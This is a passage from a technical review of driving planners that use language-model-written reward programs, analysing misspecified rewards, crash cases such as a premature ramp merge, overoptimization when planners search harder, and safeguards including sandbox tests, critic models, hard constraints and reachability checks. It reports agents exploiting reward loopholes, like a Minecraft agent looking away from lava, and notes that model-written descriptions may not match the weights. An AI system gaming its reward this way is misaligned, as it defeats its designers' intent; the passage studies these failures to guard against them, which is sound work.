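Driving results may depend on the particular program as strongly as DoorKey results do, but this is only a guess. If they do, the Diffusion-ES tests missed the main source of variation, because they used only one program per instruction. The closest count for traffic comes from Liu and colleagues' check of generated cost functions, which covered only nine descriptions. A more informative test of Diffusion-ES would have the language model write ten separate programs for each instruction and would use every one of them to drive. It would also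 include instructions unlike any in the prompt.

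## Faithful code that still produces the wrong driving

A generated reward can run without errors, match the passenger's instruction and still give its highest score to driving that nobody wanted. Having the language model write ten programs instead of one would not reveal this misspecification if the instruction itself leaves something out or is wrong about the road.

### A merge that had not happened yet

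Martinez-Baselga and colleagues showed one such failure in a simulated ramp merge. The ego vehicle had to slow down for a driver who would not make room, then join the main lane and speed up. The team wrote two descriptions of the situation, and GPT-4o-mini turned each into cost weights. The cautious description put safety ahead of progress and ruled out entering a conflict zone without a clear gap. The fast description, intended for use after the merge, stated that the car "has safely joined the lane" and that "No immediate collision risk is present".

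These are the three terms that matter most here, with each weight scaled by the mean rating as before:

| Term | Cautious: rating | Weight | Fast: rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1.24 | 7 | 3.08 |
| Acceleration | 5 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Small collision risks | 8 | 150 | 5 | 100 |

The collision weight is about 121 times the speed weight under the cautious description and about 32 times under the fast one. The reference speed is 10 metres per second in both cases. If the speed penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, the cautious planner would drive 2.2 metres per second below the reference speed to remove a 4% collision risk at one moment, while the fast planner would drive only 1.1 below it.

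When the team used the fast weights from the start, the car hit the other vehicle. With the cautious weights, it kept its distance but was slow to regain speed after merging. Switching from the cautious to the fast weights during the manoeuvre solved both problems.

GPT-4o-mini chose reasonable weights for the situation in the fast description. It received only text and the current settings, so it could not tell that the merge had not happened. Asking a passenger to approve the change might not help, because the passenger approves a summary of how the car will drive, not the claim about where the car is.

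The weights alone would not have revealed the danger. When the passenger was "very late", the same system used a collision weight only 25 times the speed weight and a reference speed of 20, and the car still completed its merge. The traffic in that scene cooperated, unlike the driver at the ramp.

The large fixed penalty on collision probabilities above 5% did not prevent the crash. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues attribute the crash to the low priority of collision risk, but they don't explain why the fixed penalty failed. The predicted risk may have stayed below 5% until it was too late to stop, or every sampled drive may have been above the threshold by then. In that case, the penalty would have done little to help the planner choose the least dangerous drive, because it is the same at 6% as at 90%.

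This was a single demonstration with a deliberately misplaced description, so it doesn't show how often such crashes would happen. The team leaves automatic scene descriptions to future work. In a real car, some component would have to detect when the merge is complete, and if it signalled completion too early, it could cause the same crash.

### A gap that exists only if the other driver slows

In Diffusion-ES, a false statement can change the forecast itself. In an invented version of the cut-in task, the ego vehicle has only one lane to cross, with the same promise that car 2 will slow. The ego vehicle has slowed from 10 to 5 metres per second, and car 2 is 20 metres behind it in the next lane, travelling at 10 metres per second. The lane change takes three seconds.

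The program halves car 2's predicted speed to 5. The forecast gap then stays at 20 metres, and the lane change looks safe. If car 2 does not slow, the real gap shrinks by 5 metres every second:

| Time | Real gap | Forecast with the promise | Forecast without the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | stays at 20 m | closes in 4 s |
| 1 s | 15 m | stays at 15 m | closes in 3 s |
| 2 s | 10 m | stays at 10 m | closes in 2 s |
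| 3 s | 5 m | stays at 5 m | closes in 1 s |

After three seconds, the ego vehicle is directly in front of car 2. If car 2's driver takes 0.8 seconds to react, the gap shrinks to one metre. The driver would then have to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is more than ordinary tyres allow.

Replanning normally corrects a bad forecast because the planner measures each car's speed again. It doesn't help here if the program keeps halving whatever speed is measured. The published prompt suggests that the program would keep doing so, since none of the prompt's examples cancels such a change. The forecast would then be wrong even if car 2 slowed down as promised. Once car 2 had slowed to 5, the planner would predict a speed of 2.5 and overestimate the room behind the ego vehicle.

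A larger collision penalty wouldn't prevent this crash, because the forecast contains no collision to penalise. In the ramp merge, the false statement changed only the weights, so the planner still had its usual predictions of the other vehicle.

The left-turn instruction could fail in a similar way. Yang and colleagues told the planner to yield to oncoming car 18 if it was within 20 metres, and otherwise to expect it to slow. In the prompt's closest example, the program checks the distance only once. If GPT-4 copied that pattern and car 18 was 25 metres away when the program checked, the program would predict that the car would slow. At 10 metres per second, car 18 would be within 20 metres half a second later, but the program would not check again. A single check fits the literal wording, though the speaker probably meant the rule to apply throughout the turn.

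These crashes are inferred from how the programs work. The Diffusion-ES tests were unlikely to reveal them, because the simulated drivers brake for a car that pulls in ahead.

A Google test car made the same kind of mistake on a public road on 14 February 2016, with no language model involved. It hit the side of a bus while moving back towards the centre of its lane to get around an obstruction. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* reports that the car was travelling at about 3 kilometres per hour and the bus at 24. Nobody was hurt. Google said the car had "predicted that [the bus] would yield to us because we were ahead of it", according to the Journal.

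The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. *Google self-driving car collides with bus* reports that Google then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. A passenger who tells the car that a driver will make room makes the same kind of guess as the test driver.

### Why more search can make driving worse

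A planner that compares more trajectories has more chances to find one that the reward overrates, so searching harder may not help. Suppose 128 trajectories are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score will be about 0.26 too high. With the 15 candidates of PDM-Closed, it would be about 0.17 too high.

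This does no harm when all the trajectories are equally good. But suppose one has a true value of 0.9 and the others 0.7, with the same errors as before. A worse trajectory then scores highest about 8% of the time if there is only one alternative, and about 71% of the time if there are 127, because at least one of them probably has a large error that raises its score.

The errors in a reward program are not random noise, and they can be much worse for the planner. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a limit on how far the top-scoring of N plans can be overrated relative to the average plan when the errors have standard deviation σ:

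$$\text{largest possible overrating} = \sigma\sqrt{N-1}.$$

For 128 trajectories and σ = 0.1, this limit is 1.13, more than four times the average for independent errors. It is reached when the score is accurate for 127 trajectories and badly wrong for one, as would happen with a loophole in an otherwise sound reward.

Bakshi and Bose measured the effect in simulated robots. They trained small networks to score behaviour from comparisons between pairs of recordings. An MPPI planner then used a network's scores to choose among 256 variations on the plan of an existing policy, which had learned by imitation. They made the search harder by giving the highest-scoring plans more weight. The table shows the true return, which the planner using the learned score never received:

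| Task and source of comparisons | Existing policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 by a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

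Hard search on the learned score did worse than gentle search in every row. For the hopping robot, search on the true reward also gave a poor result, so the planner caused part of that loss. Search did help on the window-opening task, where the return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search.

The drawer test based on a person's judgements is the most worrying. The person agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they made a choice, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, even though the existing policy had opened it every time. Further tests suggested the cause was 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. A planner mostly compares plans that are all fairly good, so it depends on these close judgements.

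Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. One drawer network matched 88% of the comparisons that Bakshi and Bose had kept out of training, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns.

Learned scorers have produced similar results in driving. Rao and colleagues added 960 candidate trajectories to the 64 from each of six planners. The best available trajectory improved by 0.22 to 1.47 points on a 100-point scale, but the one selected by a single scorer got worse by 1.49 to 1.89 points.

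Xu and colleagues tested several scorers with a planner called DrivoR, which scores 54.6 on its own. With a scorer called GTRS-A, choosing among DrivoR's existing proposals reduced the score to 38.2, and searching for new trajectories reduced it to 24.7. With another scorer, SparseDriveV2, choosing among the proposals reduced the score to 39.0, and searching reduced it to 40.1. Searching may have been slightly less harmful with SparseDriveV2 because the search penalised moving away from the original trajectory.

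Even with DrivoR's own scorer, which worked best, the search did worse than the original planner in 18% to 35% of scenes, depending on the planner and benchmark. Most of these losses were small. In tests with another planner, results peaked after five rounds of search and then declined.

None of these experiments used a reward program. On nuPlan, the full search of Diffusion-ES did slightly better than the reduced one. The method's base reward closely follows nuPlan's scoring rule, so the two are unlikely to differ much. A reward program that adds terms or changes a forecast does not match a benchmark this closely. Harder search would likely make the program's mistakes more harmful, but Yang and colleagues did not measure this.

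### What a model of human driving can rule out

The diffusion model in Diffusion-ES should limit this problem, because it makes every candidate resemble recorded driving and so removes many of the strange trajectories on which a reward is most likely to be wrong. For example, a plain optimiser might find that a violent swerve earns the lane bonus half a second sooner. Denoising would turn that swerve into something like an ordinary lane change, so the search would rarely score it.

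It doesn't remove the mistakes in this section's examples. Joining a lane and accelerating is normal human driving, as is moving left in front of another car. The same sequence of positions can be safe on an empty road and cause a crash beside car 2. Only the reward can separate these cases, and it relies on the forecast, which the instruction may have changed.

Even a model given the scene as input might propose the early merge, because people do merge at ramps and the right moment depends on what one particular driver does next.

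Yang and colleagues did not test their planner on deliberately faulty rewards, so both the protection and its limits are inferences. The robot experiments suggest that starting from sensible behaviour isn't enough protection. Bakshi and Bose's planner searched around a policy that could already open the drawer, but when it searched hard, it still found plans that left the drawer shut.

### Hand-written rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked

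Driving rewards had serious flaws before language models wrote any. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by trial and error, and examined ten of them in detail. They proposed eight checks, which apply equally to cost functions:

| Question about the reward | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does it encourage a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did |
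| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much crash risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Does the trained car exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases; one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
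| Did the designers adjust it until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper describe the whole task? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 30 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre journey, the car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 30 = 20 points, which is more than the parked car's zero.

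A bigger penalty fixes that ranking but may still accept far too much risk. The third check finds the probability p of a successful journey at which driving and staying parked have the same value:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With a penalty of 150 points, a successful journey earns 100 and a crash halfway earns −100, so the average reward stays positive until the crash probability p reaches one half, or about one crash every 15 kilometres. Lowering that threshold to one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of about 10 million points.

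Even the strictest of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimate a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States does. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody.

One reason for small crash penalties is that a car that drives badly may learn not to move if it loses millions of points whenever it crashes. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

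These papers are old and their rewards are not representative of today's planners, but the second check is still useful. In a nuPlan scene where the human driver kept moving, the benchmark gives a score of 0 both to a planner that causes a crash with another vehicle and to one that never moves. Any drive with some chance of success therefore has a higher expected score than staying put.

### The same check on a lane-change bonus

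Knox and colleagues' checks also apply to the terms that a language model adds. Suppose staying in the lane has a base reward of 0.90, a safe lane change 0.85 because it is slightly less comfortable, and a lane change that ends in a crash 0. A program then adds a bonus for reaching the left lane, which the car collects even if it crashes:

| Bonus | Stay in lane | Safe lane change | Lane change with a crash | Crash risk the reward accepts |
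|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.87 | 0.02 | none, and the car ignores the request |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | **0.95** | 0.10 | up to 5.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | **1.15** | 0.30 | up to 29% |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | **1.85** | 1.00 | any |

With a bonus of 1.00, the reward fails the ranking check. If the left lane is full and every lane change leads to a crash, crashing scores higher than staying in the current lane. The program implements the instruction "Change to the left lane" correctly, and only the size of the bonus is wrong.

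The middle rows pass the ranking check but let the car take far too much risk. The bonus has to exceed 0.05 for the car to change lanes at all, but stay below about 0.0501 for it to accept no more than one crash in 10,000 attempts. An engineer could hardly hit that range in one scene, let alone in every scene. Cancelling the bonus after a crash helps only a little, because with a bonus of 0.30 the car would still accept a crash risk of almost 22%.

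These percentages apply to a planner that weighs several possible futures. Diffusion-ES uses only one forecast, so with a bonus below 0.90 it would never choose a lane change with a predicted crash over staying in the lane. Its safety would then depend on the forecast being right. The paper doesn't give the size of its lane-following term, so readers can't tell whether the real reward meets the 0.90 threshold.

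Knox and colleagues' first check raises a different problem, because many instructions specify how to drive instead of the outcome the passenger wants. In the yielding task, for example, the speaker never said the aim was to let car 8 pass. If car 8 also moved left, code that waited for it to get ahead would still match the instruction, but it would keep the ego vehicle in the left lane, blocking car 8.

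### Rewards that leave the car standing still

Recent papers on training driving policies describe policies that are too cautious more often than policies that learn to crash. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several earlier rewards, including one that only penalised collisions. A policy trained on that reward learned to drive at close to zero speed. The reward is misspecified, because a car that never moves avoids almost every penalty, and more training would not change that.

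Adding hints about good driving to a reward function can create new problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Combined with the usual safety terms, this can leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely. *CaRL* reports that policies trained with large batches on Roach, an older, detailed reward, stopped driving on many routes because a stationary car still earned reward for its position and direction.

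*Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a parking example in which a fixed weighted sum penalises the car for facing the wrong way even when it is far from the space. The penalty makes sense for the last few metres, but applied earlier it can make the car spin in circles. The problem in the ramp merge had a similar cause, since the fast weights suited only the final stage.

In the Roach and parking examples, training got stuck on poor behaviour, although the reward may have given better driving a higher score. A planner that searches afresh at every step might avoid this problem, but it would still stop the car if stopping scored highest. For example, if a passenger in heavy traffic said "Don't get close to anyone", a program could add a large penalty for nearby vehicles, and the best-scoring trajectory might be to wait at the junction until the road was empty.

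## Checking a generated reward and limiting the harm it can do

A reward program that crashes, a lane bonus that is too large and a false assurance about what another driver will do need different safeguards. Some can be applied before the planner uses a new reward, and others limit what the car does while driving. Much of the evidence comes from robot arms, video games and planners without generated rewards, so any judgement of how well these safeguards would work in a system such as Diffusion-ES is partly inference.

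### Running the program on invented scenes

The easiest check is to run the new program in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can't open files, use the network or touch the real planner. The sandbox gives the program made-up road scenes as input and stops it if it takes too long. This catches calls to functions that don't exist, undefined variables, and loops that never pause, which would freeze the planner.

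How many errors a sandbox test catches depends on the scenes it uses. For example, it exposes the undefined `done` in the Diffusion-ES prompt only if one of the scenes has no fast car on the left. Programs that pause are harder to test. If the dummy scene never changes, the overtaking program never gets past its first pause, so the test misses any error in the lines that bring the car back. The test has to move the ego vehicle into the right lane, then past car 4, then back.

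The sandbox could also compare the planner's settings before and after the program runs. This check would flag the reconstructed overtaking program, which never restores car 21's forecast, but not the prompt's reversed speed test, which only affects when a lane change happens.

When a program fails, the system can ask the language model to repair it or to start again. Sun and colleagues start again, because a model that repairs an error may also change correct logic. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), who generated rewards for training Minecraft agents in *Auto MC-Reward*, instead sent the error message back to the model. They note that some errors appear only when the code runs in the game.

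### Review by a second language model

Auto MC-Reward was also an early test of having one language model check another's reward. GPT-4 wrote the code, starting with comments that explained the design. A separate GPT-4 prompt, the Reward Critic, checked whether the code matched those comments, met the requirements and accounted for the game's rules. If the code failed a check, the first model revised it, for up to three rounds.

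In one task, an agent had to find diamonds underground without dying in lava. Adding the critic raised the success rate from 35.1% to 40.5%. A third component, which examined failed attempts and suggested changes, raised the rate to 43.1% without the critic and 45.2% with it. Li and colleagues credit the critic with removing errors such as a lava penalty that refers to "magma", a word the game does not use for lava, so that the code runs but the penalty never applies. When the third component is also used, however, the critic adds only 2.1 points, which could be chance, as there is no measure of spread.

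The critic checks only the reward code, not the behaviour the agent learns from it. One revised reward penalised the agent for having lava in view. The agent learned to look up or down to keep the lava out of view, which also stopped it from exploring. The code worked as intended, and the problem showed up only in recordings of the agent playing. The refinement loop that Liu and colleagues built for traffic simulation relied on the resulting trajectories for the same reason.

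A model reviewing the reward code might well notice that a function called `speed_exceeds_limit` tests the opposite of its name, but it would be much less likely to notice that a lane bonus should be 0.05 instead of 1.00, because the right size depends on the rest of the reward and on the traffic. Today's models read code far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they would still need to see the resulting drive to judge the bonus.

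### Do successful drives outscore failed ones?

CARD, the method of Sun and colleagues, tests a reward on recorded attempts before spending time on training. It calculates the average reward per step of each recording τ,

$$\bar R(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where |τ| is the number of steps and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The reward passes if the worst success beats the best failure:

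$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar R(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar R(\tau).$$

Dividing by the length matters because a successful attempt often ends early, and a long failure could otherwise win by collecting points for longer.

Suppose a passenger asks the car to overtake car 4. The generated reward gives three points for getting ahead but also, by mistake, one point for every second spent beside car 4. With no discount, four recorded drives would score as follows:

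| Drive | Length | Time beside car 4 | Total reward | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes quickly | 10 s | 2 s | 5 | 0.50 |
| Overtakes slowly | 15 s | 6 s | 9 | 0.60 |
| Stays beside car 4 | 15 s | 12 s | 12 | **0.80** |
| Stays behind car 4 | 15 s | 0 s | 0 | 0.00 |

The worst success scores 0.50 and the best failure 0.80, so the test rejects the reward without any further driving.

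In practice, Sun and colleagues used a looser version that accepts a reward if the order is right more than 80% of the time. This can let the same mistake through. If the recordings contain nine failures in which the car stayed behind and one in which it stayed alongside, 90% of the success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the reward is accepted.

Even the strict version does not compare one failure with another. The earlier lane-change reward with a bonus of 1.00 passes because a safe lane change scores highest, even though a crash scores higher than staying in the lane. Engineers would need Knox and colleagues' ranking check to catch that error.

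The evidence for the test is indirect. On three robot-arm tasks, policies did clearly worse when GPT-4 no longer received feedback from it. CARD also has to skip the test for the first reward it writes, because there are no recordings yet. The same problem would arise with a new request in a car. Engineers could generate drives in a simulator, but something would have to label each one a success or a failure, which is easy for "overtake car 4" but hard for "drive more gently".

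### What the passenger approves

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues leave the final check to the passenger, who sees GPT-4o-mini's description of the change but not the weights or cost terms. If the passenger objects, the objection is added to the conversation and the model tries again until the passenger agrees.

This should catch some misunderstandings. If a passenger says "let him in" and the description is that the car will speed up to hold its place, the mistake is obvious. But the passenger approves only the description, and nothing guarantees that the weights match it. The dizzy passenger's description listed gentler turns and no sudden acceleration, but the measured drive did not match this. The description also omitted the lower weight on small collision risks.

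The description of a proposal can be unclear even when its numbers are sensible. In one test, the passenger asked the car to be "super fast", then rejected the resulting proposal and asked it to keep things safe. The new description said that the car would drive "faster than before". The new reference speed was 12 metres per second, lower than the 15 in the rejected proposal but higher than the original speed, which was presumably 10. A passenger who took "before" to mean the rejected proposal would think the model had ignored the correction.

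The team scripted four conversations and ran no user trial. The passenger did not catch an error in any of the conversations. The objections only changed or repeated the request, as when the dizzy passenger felt better. The resulting ratings were similar to those from making the two requests one after the other, so corrections do reach the planner. It is unknown how often real people would notice a wrong description, or how carefully they would read one in traffic.

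Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's explanations may not be faithful, and they let the passenger give more feedback during the drive. That helps with an uncomfortable ride but comes too late to prevent a collision. A description based on simulating the planner with the new reward might be more trustworthy, because it would reflect what the planner does with the weights. An example is "The car will move left in about four seconds, behind the white van."

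### Large penalties and true constraints

Once the car is driving with the new reward, the next safeguard is a set of limits on collisions and leaving the road that the language model cannot edit. Engineers can build such a limit in two ways. Suppose J is the cost of a trajectory and g is positive whenever the trajectory breaks the limit. A penalty adds a fixed amount μ to the cost of a violation:

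$$\min_\tau\; J(\tau) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[g(\tau) > 0].$$

A constraint removes violating trajectories from the choice altogether:

$$\min_\tau\; J(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\tau) \le 0.$$

With a penalty, the planner can still choose a violation if doing so lowers the rest of the objective by more than μ, and the language model may control how large that reduction can be. For the "very late" passenger, the Delft speed weight is 4.57 and the reference speed is 20 metres per second. If the speed term squares the gap from the reference speed, driving at 4.5 instead of 3.5 metres per second for a single step lowers the objective by about 146. A penalty of 100 would not stop the planner from breaking the limit to gain that speed. The Delft planner's fixed penalty is described only as very high, and it did not prevent the ramp-merge collision.

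If every candidate breaks the limit, the penalty no longer affects the choice, and the planner picks the candidate that scores best on the rest of the reward. A constrained planner instead reports that it has no solution, and another part of the system has to take over.

Many planners can only approximate a constraint. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) used MPPI, which cannot enforce hard constraints, so it substituted a penalty of 100. In a scenario with a congested three-lane highway and a passenger in a hurry, GPT-4o used an image of the road to choose whether to change lanes. Before carrying out a lane change, the system checked whether it was feasible. If it wasn't, the controller spent a limited time adjusting speed and steering to make it possible. If that failed, it rejected the request, reported this to GPT-4o and went back to the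 previous manoeuvre.

This system never crashed in 30 simulated drives of 50 seconds each. A simpler version, in which a basic controller carried out GPT-4o's choices without planning around other vehicles, finished only 4 of 30 drives without a collision. Most of that gap probably comes from the planner rather than the feasibility check. When Atsuta and colleagues kept the planner but removed the check, 94.8% of lane changes kept a safe distance, compared with 100% for the full system.

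Their most useful result is that the planner's limits made up for GPT-4o's much riskier decisions when the prompt did not tell it to keep a safe distance. With that instruction, GPT-4o made 133 lane-change decisions, of which the controller adjusted seven and rejected two. Without it, GPT-4o made 158 and the controller adjusted 52, but there were no collisions and every lane change kept a safe distance. However, the simulation paused while GPT-4o was answering, and the team concedes that the feasibility check is not strict, because it reuses the controls planned one step earlier.

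### Rejecting decisions with reachability analysis

Even a true constraint cannot prevent a collision that the forecast does not predict, as in the earlier cut-in example. Reachability analysis avoids relying on a single forecast by calculating everywhere the other vehicles could be.

In that example, car 2 is 20 metres behind the ego vehicle and travelling at 10 metres per second. Suppose it can brake at 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3. After three seconds, it could be anywhere between 8 and 44 metres ahead of where it started. An ego vehicle that moves over at a steady 5 metres per second would be 35 metres ahead of that same point, inside the range, so the check rejects the trajectory whatever the passenger has promised. This works only if the check uses its own predictions, which the reward program cannot change.

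Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, applied the idea to decisions made by a language model. GPT-4o ranks three combinations of speed and lane, such as "accelerate, right lane". The system translates each into a logical formula φ, for example that the car must end up in the right lane and stay there. It then calculates the set of states the ego vehicle could reach at each time step k while obeying φ and avoiding every place another vehicle might occupy. A decision passes if that set never becomes empty before the end of the horizon h:

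$$\mathcal{R}_k(\varphi) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } k = 0, \dots, h.$$

The car uses the highest-ranked decision that passes. If none does, it follows a fail-safe trajectory.

In one example, the car was approaching traffic lights when it was given the command "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because every possible position then overlapped with the car ahead. The second choice, moving right at a steady speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. However, this third choice failed when the system also required the car to follow German traffic rules, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking hard. The fail-safe trajectory then brought the car to a stop.

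The closed-loop tests used highway-env, with ten starting scenes run three times in each of three traffic settings. Each run lasted six seconds. Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model chooses driving actions with the help of stored experience. These are the results for the setting in which DiLu crashed most, with the average distance covering only completed runs:

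| System | Runs without a collision | Distance | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, one forecast per car | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, one forecast, traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all possible positions | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all possible positions, traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Neither version that considered all possible positions had a collision in its 90 runs across the three settings. The check was much weaker with a single forecast per car. In the lightest traffic, 83.3% of runs with that version finished without a collision, compared with 93.3% for DiLu. This result is the most relevant to generated rewards because Diffusion-ES also relies on one forecast per car, which the program can edit.

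The added caution led to more unnecessary hard braking. In the lightest traffic, the version with all possible positions and no traffic rules obeyed the rule against such braking for 16.2 of 30 steps on average, compared with 24.4 for DiLu. The traffic rules shortened the distance travelled mainly because many scenes began with the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first.

The guarantee assumes that other drivers stay within the modelled limits and follow the assumed traffic rules, and that the car detects their positions correctly. Finding the exact reachable set would take too long, so the system calculates a slightly larger one. An empty set therefore proves that a decision won't work, but there may be no drivable path even when the set isn't empty. Safety over longer periods depends on the fail-safe trajectory.

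The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, so a planner could run the check often. In a system with a generated reward, it could test the trajectory the planner selects or limit the search to the reachable set, as Lin and colleagues did with a sampling planner. It would not catch a misunderstood instruction if the resulting manoeuvre is safe, such as changing into the wrong lane when that lane is empty.

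### A fallback that is ready in advance

When no decision passes the check, the car can brake, but braking can come too late. In the SanDRA tests that used traffic rules and one forecast per car, the fail-safe mode was active a quarter of the time, and a run could still end in a crash if the car had already reached a position with no safe way out.

Lin and colleagues therefore calculate a fail-safe trajectory alongside every decision. This trajectory must end in a state that the car can safely maintain for as long as necessary, such as standing still or following the car ahead with a controller proven to be safe. If the next check fails, the car can still follow the fail-safe trajectory from the previous check. As long as the check's assumptions hold, a wrong new reward can't leave the car without a safe option.

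Stopping the car is a drastic response to a faulty reward, and it creates new risks on a fast road. Atsuta and colleagues instead have the car return to the previous manoeuvre. A planner like Diffusion-ES could similarly switch off the generated program and continue with the base reward. It would also have to undo any changes the program had made to forecasts and speed limits, or the base reward would score trajectories using incorrect information about the road. If the car were halfway between lanes, the planner would still need a safe way to finish or abandon the lane change.

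### Treating the stated reward as evidence

All these checks treat the reward as either acceptable or not. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating it instead as evidence about what its designer wanted. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works in those, but it may lead to unintended behaviour in a new one, such as a type of terrain they never considered.

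The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a stated reward r̃ if it produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, a point that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_r(\tilde r)\big),$$

where r is the true reward, V is how well a planner that follows r̃ does by the standard of r in those situations, and β reflects how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible r.

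In the Diffusion-ES prompt, the code for "slow down" halves the car's speed. If the engineers were thinking of a street at 10 metres per second, they might have meant "drive at half speed" or "drive 5 metres per second slower", since both give 5 metres per second. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, the first gives 15 and the second gives 25. The code contains only the first meaning, but the situation it was written for is consistent with both. A cautious planner would consider both and perhaps ask the passenger.

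A language model makes it easy to get several candidate rewards, because the system can ask for the program more than once. The planner then needs a rule for combining them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several, including maximising the worst-case reward and comparing rewards with a baseline. The choice of rule matters, as the invented case of the slow van shows. Suppose three programs for "I'm late" set the progress weight to 1, 2 and 10:

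| Candidate | Lowest score | Average score | Largest shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | **2.2** | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Wait for a gap, then pass | 2.1 | **5.1** | **0.2** |
| Force a way into a short gap | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

The worst-case rule keeps the car behind the van because the most cautious program determines the outcome. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average, another common rule, does the same. Both rules would often ignore a passenger's request when it made the programs disagree. The average and the largest shortfall both favour waiting for a gap, which is probably what the passenger wanted, though a program that produces very large numbers could dominate either rule.

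Evidence from outside driving also suggests that pessimism is not always best. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a small language model on mathematics problems with several unreliable judges. A method that preserved the judges' disagreement was more robust to their noise than methods that took the lowest score or subtracted the standard deviation.

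Using several reward programs protects only against mistakes that differ between them, such as a reversed comparison in one of ten. It does not help when the passenger's instruction is wrong about the road.

### Comparing rewards while the learner is weak

Another way to use several rewards is to try each one and keep the best. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined when such comparisons can be trusted during training in *RHyVE*. They paused a partly trained policy, made a copy for each reward, trained the copies briefly and measured which did best at the actual task. All the copies started from the same policy, so chance differences in earlier training could not give one reward an advantage.

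In the main task, a robot arm had to open a cabinet, with three hand-designed rewards to compare. At the earliest checkpoint, repeated comparisons often gave different results, and the margins were tiny. The policy was too weak to reach the situations in which the rewards differ. At the next checkpoint, a reward other than the early favourite consistently won the longer comparisons.

Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become informative once the policy is competent enough, but their detailed results only partly support this. At the third checkpoint, one reward reliably won the short comparisons and another reliably won the longest. At the fourth, no comparison met their standard for reliability. A more competent policy seems necessary for a trustworthy ranking, but it is not sufficient.

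The best reward can also change during training. Starting with an easier reward and then switching to the real objective raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389, and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163. With eight runs per method, the difference in peak scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Part of it may also come from the extra computation used for the comparisons, since training on the real objective alone reached a peak of 0.339 when given the same amount. No single schedule worked best for every set of rewards written by a language model.

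Online planning avoids the central problem because it has no learner. Diffusion-ES can search as well for the first request as for the hundredth, so engineers could compare rewards immediately by planning with each one in a simulator and looking at the resulting drives. With the reduced search, a single planning step would take about five seconds in total for ten rewards. A whole manoeuvre would take much longer unless the searches ran in parallel.

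A weak search could still mislead them, much as a weak learner could. If the planner scores only 96 candidates and none of them weaves through dense traffic, the right reward for weaving looks no better than a wrong one. A weak search may also miss a loophole that a harder search would exploit, as in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments. The comparison should therefore use the same search that the car will later use. It also needs a way to judge the drives independently of the rewards, and for a request such as "I'm in a hurry", the passenger may have to judge them.
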